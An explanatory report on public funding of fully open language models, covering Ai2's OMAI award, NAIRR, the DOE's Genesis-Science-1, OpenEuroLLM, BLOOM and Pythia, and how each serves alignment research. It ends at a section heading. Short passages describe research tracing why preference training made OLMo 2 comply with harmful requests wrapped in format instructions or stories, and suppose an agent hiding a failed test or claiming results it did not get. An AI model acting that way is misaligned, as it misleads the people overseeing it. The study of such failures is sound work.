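# Public funding of fully open language models as scientific infrastructure

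## What a fully open language model is and why anyone would fund one

A fully open language model is one whose developer releases its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the finished model), the text it was trained on, the training code and, usually, copies saved during training, so that others can retrace how it was made. Most language models that people use come with much less. Since 2021, several public bodies have helped pay for more open models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chip-maker NVIDIA support the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The European Union funds the OpenEuroLLM consortium, and Swiss public institutions have built a model called Apertus.

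Backers fund these models for several reasons, including helping smaller languages survive and gaining independence from American and Chinese companies. Another reason is to support alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out when and why they do not. A researcher who can see how a model was made has a better chance of explaining what it does wrong.

### How a language model is made

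A language model gives a probability to a piece of text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and works out how likely each token is, given the ones before it. The probability of the whole is the product of those steps:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The program generates text by computing a probability for each possible next token, picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers train the program by repeatedly giving it real text and slightly adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

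Developers begin by building a corpus of training text. They collect web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, filter out the junk and remove duplicates. For Olmo 3, its current family of models, Ai2 released both a pool of about 9 trillion cleaned tokens and the mix of roughly 6 trillion drawn from it for training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The mix matters more to someone who wants to explain the model, because it is the text the model was trained on.

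Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing. The model works through the corpus in small batches, learning to predict text. This produces a set of weights, a log of the run and, if the developers kept them, checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular points in its training. *OLMo* (2024) documents Ai2's first release in this line, which included more than 500 checkpoints per model, one for every 1,000 training steps, and tools for looking up which text the model had seen at each step. Developers now often add shorter stages at the end of pretraining. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and instructions, then on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given but makes a poor assistant.

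Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the usual recipe it has three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model requests with good answers and trains it to produce answers like them.
- Preference training uses preference data, pairs of answers to the same request with one marked better and one worse. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shifts the weights so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one than it was before the step began.
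- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a scoring program rewards the good ones, for instance when the solution to a mathematics problem checks out.

Each step produces a dataset and a checkpoint. The datasets are tiny compared with the corpus, but these steps shape much of the behaviour a user would notice in the model, including which requests it refuses.

### What an outsider can find out

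Developers differ in how much of this they publish. Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed, so outsiders can use it only through the company, which presents it as a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. In October 2026 Meta also released Muse Spark Open as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the weights but the training data or code is not fully public. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. Ai2's Olmo 3 is an example of a fully open model. The release announcement, also titled *Olmo 3*, counts Apertus and Stanford's Marin as fully open too, and lists Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 as open-weight models.

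Suppose a new version of a model refuses fewer dangerous requests than the old one, and someone outside the company that built it wants to know which training examples caused the change.

With a closed model, she can send the same requests to both versions, if the company still offers the old one, and count the refusals. A difference would show that something changed, but not necessarily the model, since the company may have altered a filter that sits in front of it. She could ask for structured access, in which a company gives chosen researchers controlled use of a closed model, sometimes including its internals, without releasing it. What she can learn then depends on what the company agrees to show her.

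An open-weight model lets her do much more. She can run as many requests as her hardware allows, with no company filter. She can read the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it produces an answer, and look for a pattern that accompanies refusals. She can train the model further on her own examples and see whether it refuses more or less often. If the developer has also released the base model, she can compare the model before and after post-training, although Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor of their own model, has no released base model. But she still can't answer her question, because she can't search the examples the developer trained the model on.

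She can answer it, at least in part, with a fully open model, as researchers have done for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found that the 7-billion-parameter version refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning but complied with them after DPO if the request included an instruction about the answer's format. Ai2 had released the checkpoints from before and after DPO, so the search could start from one training step and one dataset. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, then looked for the preference pairs that caused the change. They represented each test request and each pair as a long list of numbers describing a difference in the model's activations, and ranked the pairs by how closely their direction matched that of the request. A high rank shows only a correlation, so they tested for cause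 by changing the data and retraining the model, which requires the original data, the earlier checkpoint and a working copy of the recipe.

In a related case, Ai2 acknowledges that preference training improved Olmo in general but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for instance when they were presented as part of a story. Ai2 credits Goodfire with tracing part of that regression to its source, so the explanation was incomplete even though Olmo is fully open.

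Answering the refusal question required only a few post-training checkpoints and the preference data, not the trillions of tokens of pretraining text, which are the expensive and legally awkward part to publish. A company could satisfy this researcher with a much smaller release. Other questions require the pretraining text. Ettinger and colleagues describe an example from reinforcement learning. If a test's questions were already in a model's earlier training data, rewarding the model at random can raise its score as much as rewarding correct answers. A researcher who cannot see that data may credit reinforcement learning with teaching the model a skill when it has only remembered the answers.

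Openness comes in more than three grades. The European Open Source AI Index, which the Dutch Research Council helps to fund, gives models separate ratings for the data and weights of the base model, the data and weights of the finished assistant, the training code, several kinds of documentation, and the terms of access and licence. BLOOM, the first big publicly funded attempt at a fully open model, did well on some of these and badly on others.

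### What it means to call a model infrastructure

Research infrastructure is a jointly funded instrument, collection or service, such as a telescope or a seed bank, that many research groups use to study their own questions. Unlike an ordinary research grant, which is judged by its answer to the grantee's question, infrastructure has to prove useful for other people's questions, most of which nobody has thought of when it is funded.

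A language model fits the description of scientific infrastructure better than a telescope in some ways. Copies cost almost nothing, and users don't have to queue for observing time, though they still need processors to run the model. It fits worse in that it goes out of date. A language model from 2022 becomes a little less similar each year to the systems people worry about, while an old telescope can still observe the same sky.

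Support for such models takes four main forms:

- A cash grant, such as the NSF's to Ai2, can pay salaries as well as machines.
- Computing time comes as an allocation on a public supercomputer, which the centre counts in GPU hours, one GPU hour being one hour's use of one AI processor. France offers time on its Jean Zay machine free of charge for open research, as CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer* explains.
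- Donated hardware, part of what NVIDIA gives Ai2, stays with the laboratory but ages.
- Philanthropic core funding keeps an organisation running without tying the money to one project. The fortune of the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen did this for Ai2.

The differences affect what a programme can deliver. An allocation of GPU hours covers training a model and then runs out, and someone else has to pay the people who answer questions about the data two years later.

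### BLOOM and Pythia

BLOOM began in early 2021, when Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, discussed computing time with Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the French agency that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the centre that operates it. In February, according to BigScience's *Early 2021*, the group applied for 5 million GPU hours. The collaboration that grew around the application took the name BigScience. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and that hundreds contributed directly to something the project released. The model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Its makers said they built it because most researchers could not afford to train a large model, and the companies that could mostly did not release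 theirs.

The size of the public contribution is hard to determine. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists an estimate of €3 million for the computing grant from GENCI and the national research centre CNRS, and dates the final run from 11 March to 6 July 2022. Le Scao and colleagues put the training at 1,082,990 hours on 384 processors, which is consistent with 117 days of continuous running. But GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022) gives 5 million hours. That figure matches the application and probably covers the whole allocation, including the trial models trained before the team chose a design. If €3 million paid for all 5 million hours, an hour cost 60 cents; if it paid for the final run alone, an hour cost about €2.80. Outsiders have no invoice for the computing time to check, which also makes it hard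 to compare programmes that grant cash with programmes that grant computing time.

BLOOM, which GENCI described as trained "in a completely open and transparent way", was more open than its commercial contemporaries but fell short of a stricter standard. The team published only "a large initial subset" of the training text, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, the paper on the dataset. The licence also forbids certain harmful uses.

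BigScience was a one-year workshop. A grant of supercomputer time allowed it to train BLOOM, a very large model that can still be downloaded, but the grant did not create a permanent body to train the next one. BigCode, which ServiceNow and Hugging Face started in September 2022 to build open models for writing computer code, took up the workshop's approach, as ServiceNow's *BigCode, from research to product* recounts.

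Pythia followed in 2023 and reflected a different idea of what researchers need. Most of its creators were at EleutherAI, a research group started by volunteers. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed existing model families and found none suited to studying how models learn. They wanted public data, a known training order, many checkpoints, and a range of sizes built to one design. Some BLOOM models had as few as 8 checkpoints, while Pythia has 154 for each of its 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Eight of the models were trained on one corpus in exactly the same order, and the other eight on a version of it without near-duplicates. Ten of each model's checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest, and the rest are spaced evenly through the run.

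The design allows something close to a controlled experiment. Biderman and colleagues went back to a late checkpoint, changed most of the pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones, and reran the final 7% of training in one version and the final 21% in another. The retrained models scored lower on a targeted test of gender bias. The team also found that a passage's position in the training order made no difference to its chance of being memorised. Neither study would have been possible with only the finished weights.

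Pythia fits the definition of research infrastructure better than BLOOM does, because its makers built it for other people's experiments and put consistency ahead of performance. It was also far smaller, and no government led the project. Stability AI, a company, provided the computing time. This makes Pythia an awkward example for advocates of public spending. They have to show additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding, and Pythia became a useful instrument without a public programme behind it.

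Models and public programmes have both become much larger and more expensive since then. A government could spend the same money on computing time for researchers, structured access to the closed models that most people use, or something unrelated to AI. Do the benefits to alignment research justify public funding for fully open models?

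## The American programmes: the award to Ai2 and the National AI Research Resource

In August 2025 the NSF and NVIDIA announced a combined $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for American scientists. The project is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). "Multimodal" means that the models take in images, video or tables as well as text. The NSF also leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and access to models that others have built. Someone studying alignment might well need both programmes. Ai2's models are free to download, but retraining one to test an idea about its data takes processors that many university groups don't have.

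### The terms of the award

NSF is contributing $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million. NSF's share comes from its Mid-Scale Research Infrastructure programme, which funds projects too large for an individual research grant and too small to be a national facility. NSF's public record of the award, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, lists the money under major research equipment, so the American government already treats a family of language models as a scientific instrument, at least for accounting purposes.

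The agreement runs from 15 August 2025 to 31 July 2030, and most of the public money is still only planned. By November 2025 the NSF had obligated, or legally committed, $18.1 million, according to HigherGov's *Open multimodal AI infrastructure to accelerate science*, a copy of the federal award data. The NSF record showed the same sum in June 2026. Spread evenly, the award would come to $15 million a year, so this pace is not unusual. But the other three-quarters depends on later decisions by the NSF, which began terminating selected grants in bulk in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. OMAI looks safer than most NSF grants because the White House's AI Action Plan calls for leading American open models, and the NSF cites the plan in explaining the award.

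NVIDIA's share is at least partly equipment, so Ai2 can't spend the full $152 million as it likes. Wells's *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models* lists the company's AI Enterprise software and its HGX B300 systems, which are servers built around Blackwell Ultra processors. A secondary notice, CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, describes the whole $77 million as technology, resources and expertise. Neither gives a breakdown, and the federal data show no non-federal money, so outsiders can't tell how many machines Ai2 is getting or what price NVIDIA put on them. A company that donates its own products can value them at what a customer would have paid, which is more than they cost to make.

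Ai2 (2025) named Noah Smith, who directs its language research and is a professor at the University of Washington, as the project's leader. The universities of Washington, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Hawai'i at Hilo each have a co-leader. The cloud company Cirrascale runs the machines.

In return, Ai2 must produce a series of open multimodal models, keep them up to date with recent scientific papers, and write open-source interfaces that let scientists use the models, adapt them to their own data and modify them. It must also train early-career researchers. The long-term plan is a service that costs scientists little or nothing, similar to a code repository or a digital library. The expected uses range from materials and protein function to weather models, according to the abstract reproduced by HigherGov.

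Neither the announcement nor the abstract mentions AI safety or alignment. The closest the NSF comes is a plan to "address core weaknesses in today's large language models", which it lists among the first applications, alongside work on materials and proteins. The abstract also gives a reason for the award that an alignment researcher could also give: the best models are proprietary, so most AI scientists can't study them, experiment on them directly or improve them. Smith was more specific when he told Wells that having the training data makes it possible to trace a response back to similar training examples and study systematically how new behaviours relate to the data.

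So the plan includes the tools that alignment researchers want, but as something useful to scientists in general. Supporters can reasonably count this as a benefit at no extra cost. The weakness is that scientists' needs can conflict, and nothing in the public terms gives Ai2 a reason to put alignment researchers first when they do. Alignment researchers may want many small models built to one design, as in Pythia, or copies trained with a deliberate flaw for others to try to find, while a chemist wants the most capable model available.

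### What the award has delivered

Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced on 7 May 2026 that the B300 cluster was running, after almost nine months, but did not say how many processors it has. Ai2 argued that open development gets more research out of the same computing. It estimated from internal research that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes on exploratory work and the rest on the final model. A company keeps those experiments to itself, but a fully open developer can publish them so that other laboratories don't have to repeat them.

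Publishing abandoned training runs saves other researchers work if they would otherwise have run the same experiments, but Ai2 does not estimate how often that would happen. The case for publishing these runs may be stronger for alignment research than Ai2 suggests. An abandoned run often produces a model that differs from another in only one respect, and researchers need such comparisons to identify causes.

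Ai2 credits OMAI with supporting four pieces of work:

- Molmo 2, from December 2025, adds video to Ai2's multimodal family, including the ability to point at objects and follow them. Its 8-billion-parameter version beats the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on several main tests, and nine new datasets came with it.
- MolmoPoint, from March 2026, changes how a model points at part of an image. Earlier versions wrote out coordinates as text, whereas MolmoPoint selects directly from the visual features it has computed.
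- Olmo Hybrid, also from March 2026, is a 7-billion-parameter language model that mixes the attention layers of a standard transformer with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. In some cases it matched earlier models on about half the training data.
- A project on search agents trains them by reinforcement learning to reflect on failed attempts and explore better on the next one.

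Molmo 2, MolmoPoint and Olmo Hybrid all appeared before Ai2 announced that the cluster was running. The award may have paid for staff or for other computing, or Ai2 may be crediting it with work it did little to support. The project's web page, Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, has a longer list that includes Olmo 3, the research agent DR Tulu, the coding agent SERA and Bolmo, which reads text as raw bytes instead of tokens. The page also lists a training recipe called BAR, dated July 2025. If that date is right, BAR came out a month before the award began.

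Ai2 has continued to release models and software since the cluster started up. In October 2026 it published Olmo-core 3, a system for training mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and can therefore be much larger for the same amount of computing. It also released AstaBrief, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes scientific reports with citations and that Ai2 describes as open-weight. The method behind Bolmo appeared in *Nature*. On its news page, Ai2 doesn't connect any of this work to OMAI, so the cluster's contribution is still hard to judge.

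None of this work is about alignment, but some of it could be useful to alignment researchers. Olmo Hybrid, for example, would let them check whether a finding about ordinary transformers holds for a different design. Olmo 3 is probably still the most useful release for them.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 came out in November 2025 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The release includes data and checkpoints for every stage of training, and is the fullest published account of a training pipeline. The table covers the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, using figures from Ettinger and colleagues.

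| Stage | Published data | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix, 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of about 9 trillion | 44.5 days |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, 100 billion tokens from a pool of about 2 trillion | 1.5 days |
| Long-context training | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix, 100 billion tokens from long documents and midtraining data | 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Think SFT, answers with long written-out reasoning | about 2 days |
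| Preference training | Dolci Think DPO, pairs of better and worse answers | several days, with interruptions |
| Reinforcement learning | Dolci Think RL, hard problems in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat | about 5 days |

The pretraining text comes from web pages, code, mathematics, encyclopedias and a large new collection of scientific PDFs, which Ai2 converted to plain text with its own software. The PDFs also made the long-context stage possible, because 4.5 million of them are longer than 32,000 tokens. The finished model can handle about 65,000 tokens at once.

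Ai2 included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. The base model has therefore already had some training as an assistant, although researchers often treat base models as showing what a model is like before such training. An outsider wouldn't guess from the weights that Olmo 3 had this training, but anyone can look up the examples in the midtraining data.

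Ai2 trained three kinds of model from the same base. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. RL-Zero skips the first two steps of post-training and goes straight to reinforcement learning, so that researchers can study the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Because all three share a base, researchers can also investigate which branch introduced a behaviour.

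Ai2's safety tests suggest one such question: how does training a model to reason affect its safety? According to Ai2's release announcement, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 87.3, ahead of the 78.0 of Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. The 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 68.8, about level with Qwen 3 32B and well behind the 82.7 of a newer Qwen reasoning model. The two Olmo models differ in both size and training, so the gap between their scores proves little by itself. But Ai2 also released a 7-billion-parameter Think model, which researchers could compare with the Instruct model of the same size, checkpoint by checkpoint.

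Many of the pairs in the preference data come from a shortcut called delta learning, in which a large model and a small model answer the same request and the large model's answer is labelled as the better one. This saves the work of judging the answers, but the label then depends on which model wrote the answer, not on what the answer contains. For Instruct, Ai2 combined these pairs with others that an AI judge had scored. On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the combination raised the average across nine tests from 51.9 to 60.4, while either source alone gave a lower average.

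In the same data, the better answer in each pair tended to be longer, sometimes by more than 500 tokens, so a model trained on the pairs would learn to give long-winded answers. Ai2 filtered the pairs to limit the difference in length. This made the model more concise, and reinforcement learning then went more smoothly, even though the uncorrected version had started with higher scores. This is a small example of a familiar alignment problem, in which a model learns something its makers never meant to reward. Because Ai2 published the data, others could see the problem and how it was fixed.

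Ettinger and colleagues also checked for contamination, which can make random rewards look as good as real ones. When they trained the RL-Zero model with random rewards, its scores stayed flat or fell on every test they tried. This is good evidence that Ai2 had removed the test questions from the data. Other laboratories can repeat the experiment because they have both the data and the starting checkpoint.

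Ai2 also published its evaluation software, logs of the runs and small samples of the data for people who lack the resources to work with the whole corpus. The samples contain 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining. A tool called OlmoTrace searches the training data for text that matches the model's output. A match shows where the model may have picked up a phrase, but it doesn't show that the passage caused the answer.

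The December update, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, is competitive for its size but has weaker scientific knowledge than Qwen 3 32B. It scored 96.2 on the MATH test, compared with Qwen's 95.4, and 57.5 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with Qwen's 67.3.

The final run was cheap by the standards of the field. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, on a cluster of 1,024 of NVIDIA's H100 processors. At $2 per GPU hour, Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million:

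56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 GPUs × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

The December update took another 21 days on 224 processors, adding about $226,000 at the same price. These sums exclude salaries, data preparation and most of the experiments that led to the recipe. If Ai2's 82% estimate applied here, the whole effort would have used about $15 million of computing. This is a rough guess because the 56 days already include some experiments, but it suggests that the computing for a model of this kind costs about a tenth of OMAI's headline value.

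It is unclear how much of Olmo 3 OMAI paid for. The model wasn't trained on the machines NVIDIA promised, because the B300 cluster came online six months after the release. Ai2 lists Olmo 3 on the OMAI project page but leaves it out of the May 2026 list of work the award supported. The award could have covered some salaries or rented computing, since the agreement began three months before the release. But Olmo 3 also builds closely on OLMo 2, which Ai2 finished before OMAI existed. The case for additionality therefore has the same gap as with Pythia, because Ai2 was already making fully open models when the public money arrived. The award's effect will show in whether Ai2 can make larger ones, or keep making them at all.

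### The National AI Research Resource

NAIRR provides access to research resources but does not build models itself. The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). GovExec names NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies. The partners mostly contribute in kind, offering time on supercomputers and cloud services, datasets, models, licensed software and advice.

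A research team searches for and requests resources on a central website. An allocation lets the team use a machine or service, which the agency or company that owns it continues to run. The companies' technical staff help allocate what their own firms have contributed. The researcher in the refusal example could use an allocation of GPU hours to retrain an OLMo 2 checkpoint on altered data. An allocation could also let her use a company's model, if a partner had offered one, but the NSF's list of resources doesn't include access to the internals of closed models.

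The pilot has grown quickly. NSF reported that it connected more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states to resources in its first 18 months. A year later, Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, put the number at about 900 across all 50 states. When NSF announced the new operations centre, it reported more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. These counts differ but can all be right, because teams, educators and projects are different units. By the first two counts, the pilot added about 22 teams and educators a month in the first 18 months and about 42 a month in the following year.

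Unlike OMAI, NAIRR has a stated aim close to alignment, which is to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust". Its other three aims are to speed up discovery, train people and widen the use of public and private AI resources. The NSF doesn't break down its project totals by aim, so the share that went to safety or trustworthiness is unknown. This makes it impossible to compare what NAIRR has done for alignment research with what a similar sum spent on open models would have done. The NSF presumably knows what its users applied to study and could publish a breakdown with little effort.

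The pilot was due to end in January 2026. To make it permanent, the NSF has given the San Diego Supercomputer Center an award to set up an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run a new national website, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, help and train users, and set up a forum where users can say what they need. The NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

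The NSF's award for the National AI Research Resource's operations center comes to about $7 million a year. The call for proposals offered a single award of up to $35 million for up to five years, and Bruch confirms that San Diego received $35 million over five years. Tech Brew's 2025 article *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* wrongly reported that the NSF planned to spend $35 million annually for up to five years, which would come to $175 million.

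That figure also does not measure the size of NAIRR. The NSF's terms bar the centre from using the award to do research of its own or to buy and run the machines that researchers use. Most of what a research team receives comes from the partners and is not counted in the $35 million. The NSF's announcement of the centre gives no total for NAIRR as a whole. The $35 million for access is therefore not comparable with the $152 million for open models, because it covers only the centre, while the $152 million is the stated value of a whole programme.

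NAIRR also had no law of its own when Tech Brew reported on it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, had reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025 to establish it formally, but the bill had not passed. Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that government computing programmes can help researchers as long as safeguards protect their independence from both governments and companies. Her concern has some force, particularly in alignment research, where a team that wants to publish unflattering findings about a company's model may rely on a resource that the company has donated and helps to allocate. Researchers who have downloaded Olmo 3 can keep studying it whether or not Ai2 approves of their work.

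### The Department of Energy's open-weight model

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is instead developing a model for scientific computing, Genesis-Science-1, with a company called Arcee AI. The model is part of the Genesis Mission, which an executive order created in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Arcee AI announced the model on 22 July 2026 (*Genesis-Science-1*, 2026). In August, DOE made it the first of a planned series and invited others to contribute models and data (*U.S. Department of Energy Launches the Genesis Open Models Initiative*, 2026).

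The division of work reverses that of the usual public grant. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, Arcee secures the computing, prepares the training data, trains the model and handles the release. Scientists at the national laboratories supply material that has passed the department's review, such as simulation records and research software. They also design the tests and check the results. The public contribution is mainly expertise and data, and neither partner has estimated its monetary value.

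The model is meant to carry out long tasks, such as updating an old program or running a series of simulations. Arcee plans to train it in "workbenches", practice environments that contain the code, notes, partial results and failures of a real research project. The system around the model will record its prompts, tool calls and changes to code. People will have to approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources.

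Some of this would interest researchers who study how AI agents behave over long tasks. DOE's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises the weights, a technical report, and public workbench and demonstration materials, but not the training data, so Genesis-Science-1 will be an open-weight model. If it learns to hide a failed test or to claim a result it didn't get, researchers won't be able to search the original data for the cause. The department does ask for "transparent provenance" in the models that others contribute, which could mean a full account of the data or only a description. Full release might be difficult anyway, because outside contributors can set their own terms for how the project handles what they supply.

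## The European programmes: OpenEuroLLM and Apertus

The European Union and Switzerland, unlike the DOE, pay for models that come with their training data. The EU has given a three-year budget to a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, which has to apply for time on Europe's shared supercomputers. In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on a machine they run themselves. By December 2026 the Swiss had released two generations of Apertus, including versions that work as assistants, while the EU consortium had released one base model.

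### OpenEuroLLM's money and computing

OpenEuroLLM has a total budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. The EU pays €20.65 million of this, or 55%. The EU's project page, the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, gives no source for the remaining €16.75 million and lists 19 beneficiaries instead of 20. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the chip-maker AMD, co-leads it. An even split would give each partner about €620,000 a year, enough for a small team.

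The project gets its computing separately, through EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. For its first year it received 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo in Italy and 1.5 million on LUMI in Finland, according to Hajič's slides for a meeting in Poznań. In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced over 10 million more, on Leonardo, LUMI, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. This "strategic access" guarantees computing for the rest of the project, and no AI project had received it at several EuroHPC centres before.

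Even so, Hajič was still short of computing three months later. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), he named "securing more compute for creating the final models" as a significant challenge. A rough calculation suggests why. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this rule, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.9 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Ai2 used about 1.1 million GPU hours for it, a rate of roughly 10¹⁸ operations per GPU hour. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At Ai2's rate, that would take about 6 million GPU hours.

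OpenEuroLLM apparently has enough computing time for such a run, but its 10 million hours also have to cover trial runs. If these took 82% of the time, the share that Ai2 estimated for some of its own work, about 1.8 million hours would remain for final models. That would be enough to train another Olmo 3, but less than a third of what another Apertus would need. OpenEuroLLM could probably train even less than this, since Leonardo and LUMI have older and slower processors than Ai2's. The hours are also spread over four machines, and the consortium can't easily split one training run between supercomputers in different countries.

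### What the small models were for

In its first year, the consortium trained many small models to find out how to build a large one. OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) describes the first set, which the consortium made with HPLT, a project that collects and cleans web text in many languages. Each of the 38 models has 2.15 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of text in a single language. They all use the same architecture and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

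The models serve as a baseline for each language and help show whether a test is useful. Suppose a model trained only on Finnish gets steadily better at predicting Finnish text, but its score on a Finnish reading test never rises above chance. The test is then too hard, or too badly translated, to guide decisions about models of this size. OpenEuroLLM published a checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps, so anyone can plot how a model's score changes during training.

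The consortium trained a second set of 2-billion-parameter models, each on 4 trillion tokens, with languages mixed in different proportions. A larger share for one language leaves less for the rest, and many European languages have too little text to fill a large share without repetition. The consortium wanted to find the proportions that gave the best multilingual model before committing millions of GPU hours to one mix.

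The 38 monolingual models may be more useful to alignment researchers than their modest abilities suggest. Like the Pythia models, they share one design, but they differ in language instead of size. A researcher could check whether a bias in an English model also appears in the Czech and Norwegian ones, and look for its source in the training text. Each model took about 3,000 GPU hours to train, so a university group could retrain one on altered data.

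The partners also worked with LAION and other groups that publish open datasets to build MixtureVitae, a collection of permissively licensed text. OpenEuroLLM reports that it is the first such dataset to match or beat strong collections assembled without that restriction, such as DCLM. If this holds for large models, developers will find it harder to argue that they can't publish their data because good models need text they have no right to share. But the consortium listed DCLM, not MixtureVitae, among the sources for its own first large model.

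OpenEuroLLM has also used Ai2's work. Its Hugging Face account contains versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that, judging by their names, it fine-tuned on translations of Ai2's Dolci data, with English making up 25% or 75% of the mix. Using Olmo 3 let OpenEuroLLM run these trials before it had a large model of its own. This kind of reuse justifies the word "infrastructure", because Ai2 had released the data and checkpoints for its own purposes and a European project used them to study a question about other languages.

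### Prelude 9B

OpenEuroLLM's project plan called for first models by 31 July 2026 and final models by 31 January 2028 (*OELLM's Deliverables*). In July the first model, Prelude, was still in training, though the consortium was already publishing checkpoints. It announced the finished base model on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*). This was about four months after the July deadline.

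Prelude has 9 billion parameters and closely follows the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3. The consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 of Leonardo's processors. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the text. The other 20%, about 2 trillion tokens, covers 34 languages, with an average of about 59 billion tokens each. Each of the monolingual experiments used more text than that in its language, although Prelude's training text presumably included more than the average for the larger European languages.

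In the consortium's own tests, Prelude ranks among the strongest of the open models compared on multilingual benchmarks and is broadly competitive in English with other fully open models of its size. The consortium released the model with intermediate checkpoints, training data, code, logs and test results, all under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

The checkpoints are closely spaced. According to OpenEuroLLM's download page for the model, one was saved every 2,400 steps, and each step covered about 8.4 million tokens. This works out to one checkpoint every 20 billion tokens, or about 500 over the whole run.

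The training schedule also makes the checkpoints easier to experiment with. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text can move the weights, stays constant for most of the run. In the last fifth, called the annealing phase, it falls steadily and the model's performance settles. A researcher can start from a checkpoint in the constant phase, anneal it on different text and compare the result with the original. For instance, she could remove all fiction about dangerous AI from the annealing text and see whether the model describes itself differently. This takes a fraction of the compute of a full run, and a shorter annealing phase would take even less.

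The Prelude release did not include the annealing data, so a researcher cannot check what the model saw in that phase. The consortium called Prelude "fully open, end to end", but explained in a footnote that it was still preparing this data for publication. Developers often save their best text for annealing, so the missing data matters more than its share of the tokens suggests. Until the consortium publishes it, Prelude is slightly less open than Olmo 3.

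Prelude is also only a base model, so researchers can't yet use it to study how a model learns to follow instructions or refuse requests. OpenEuroLLM promised a post-trained version within weeks. Faisal reports that a 32-billion-parameter model, the same size as the larger Olmo 3, is already in training.

OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists AI safety among the things the project aims to evaluate in every official EU language, whereas OMAI's public terms don't mention safety. It also mentions "alignment", but uses the word to mean compliance with the EU's AI Act and European standards.

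### EuroLLM-22B, a separate project

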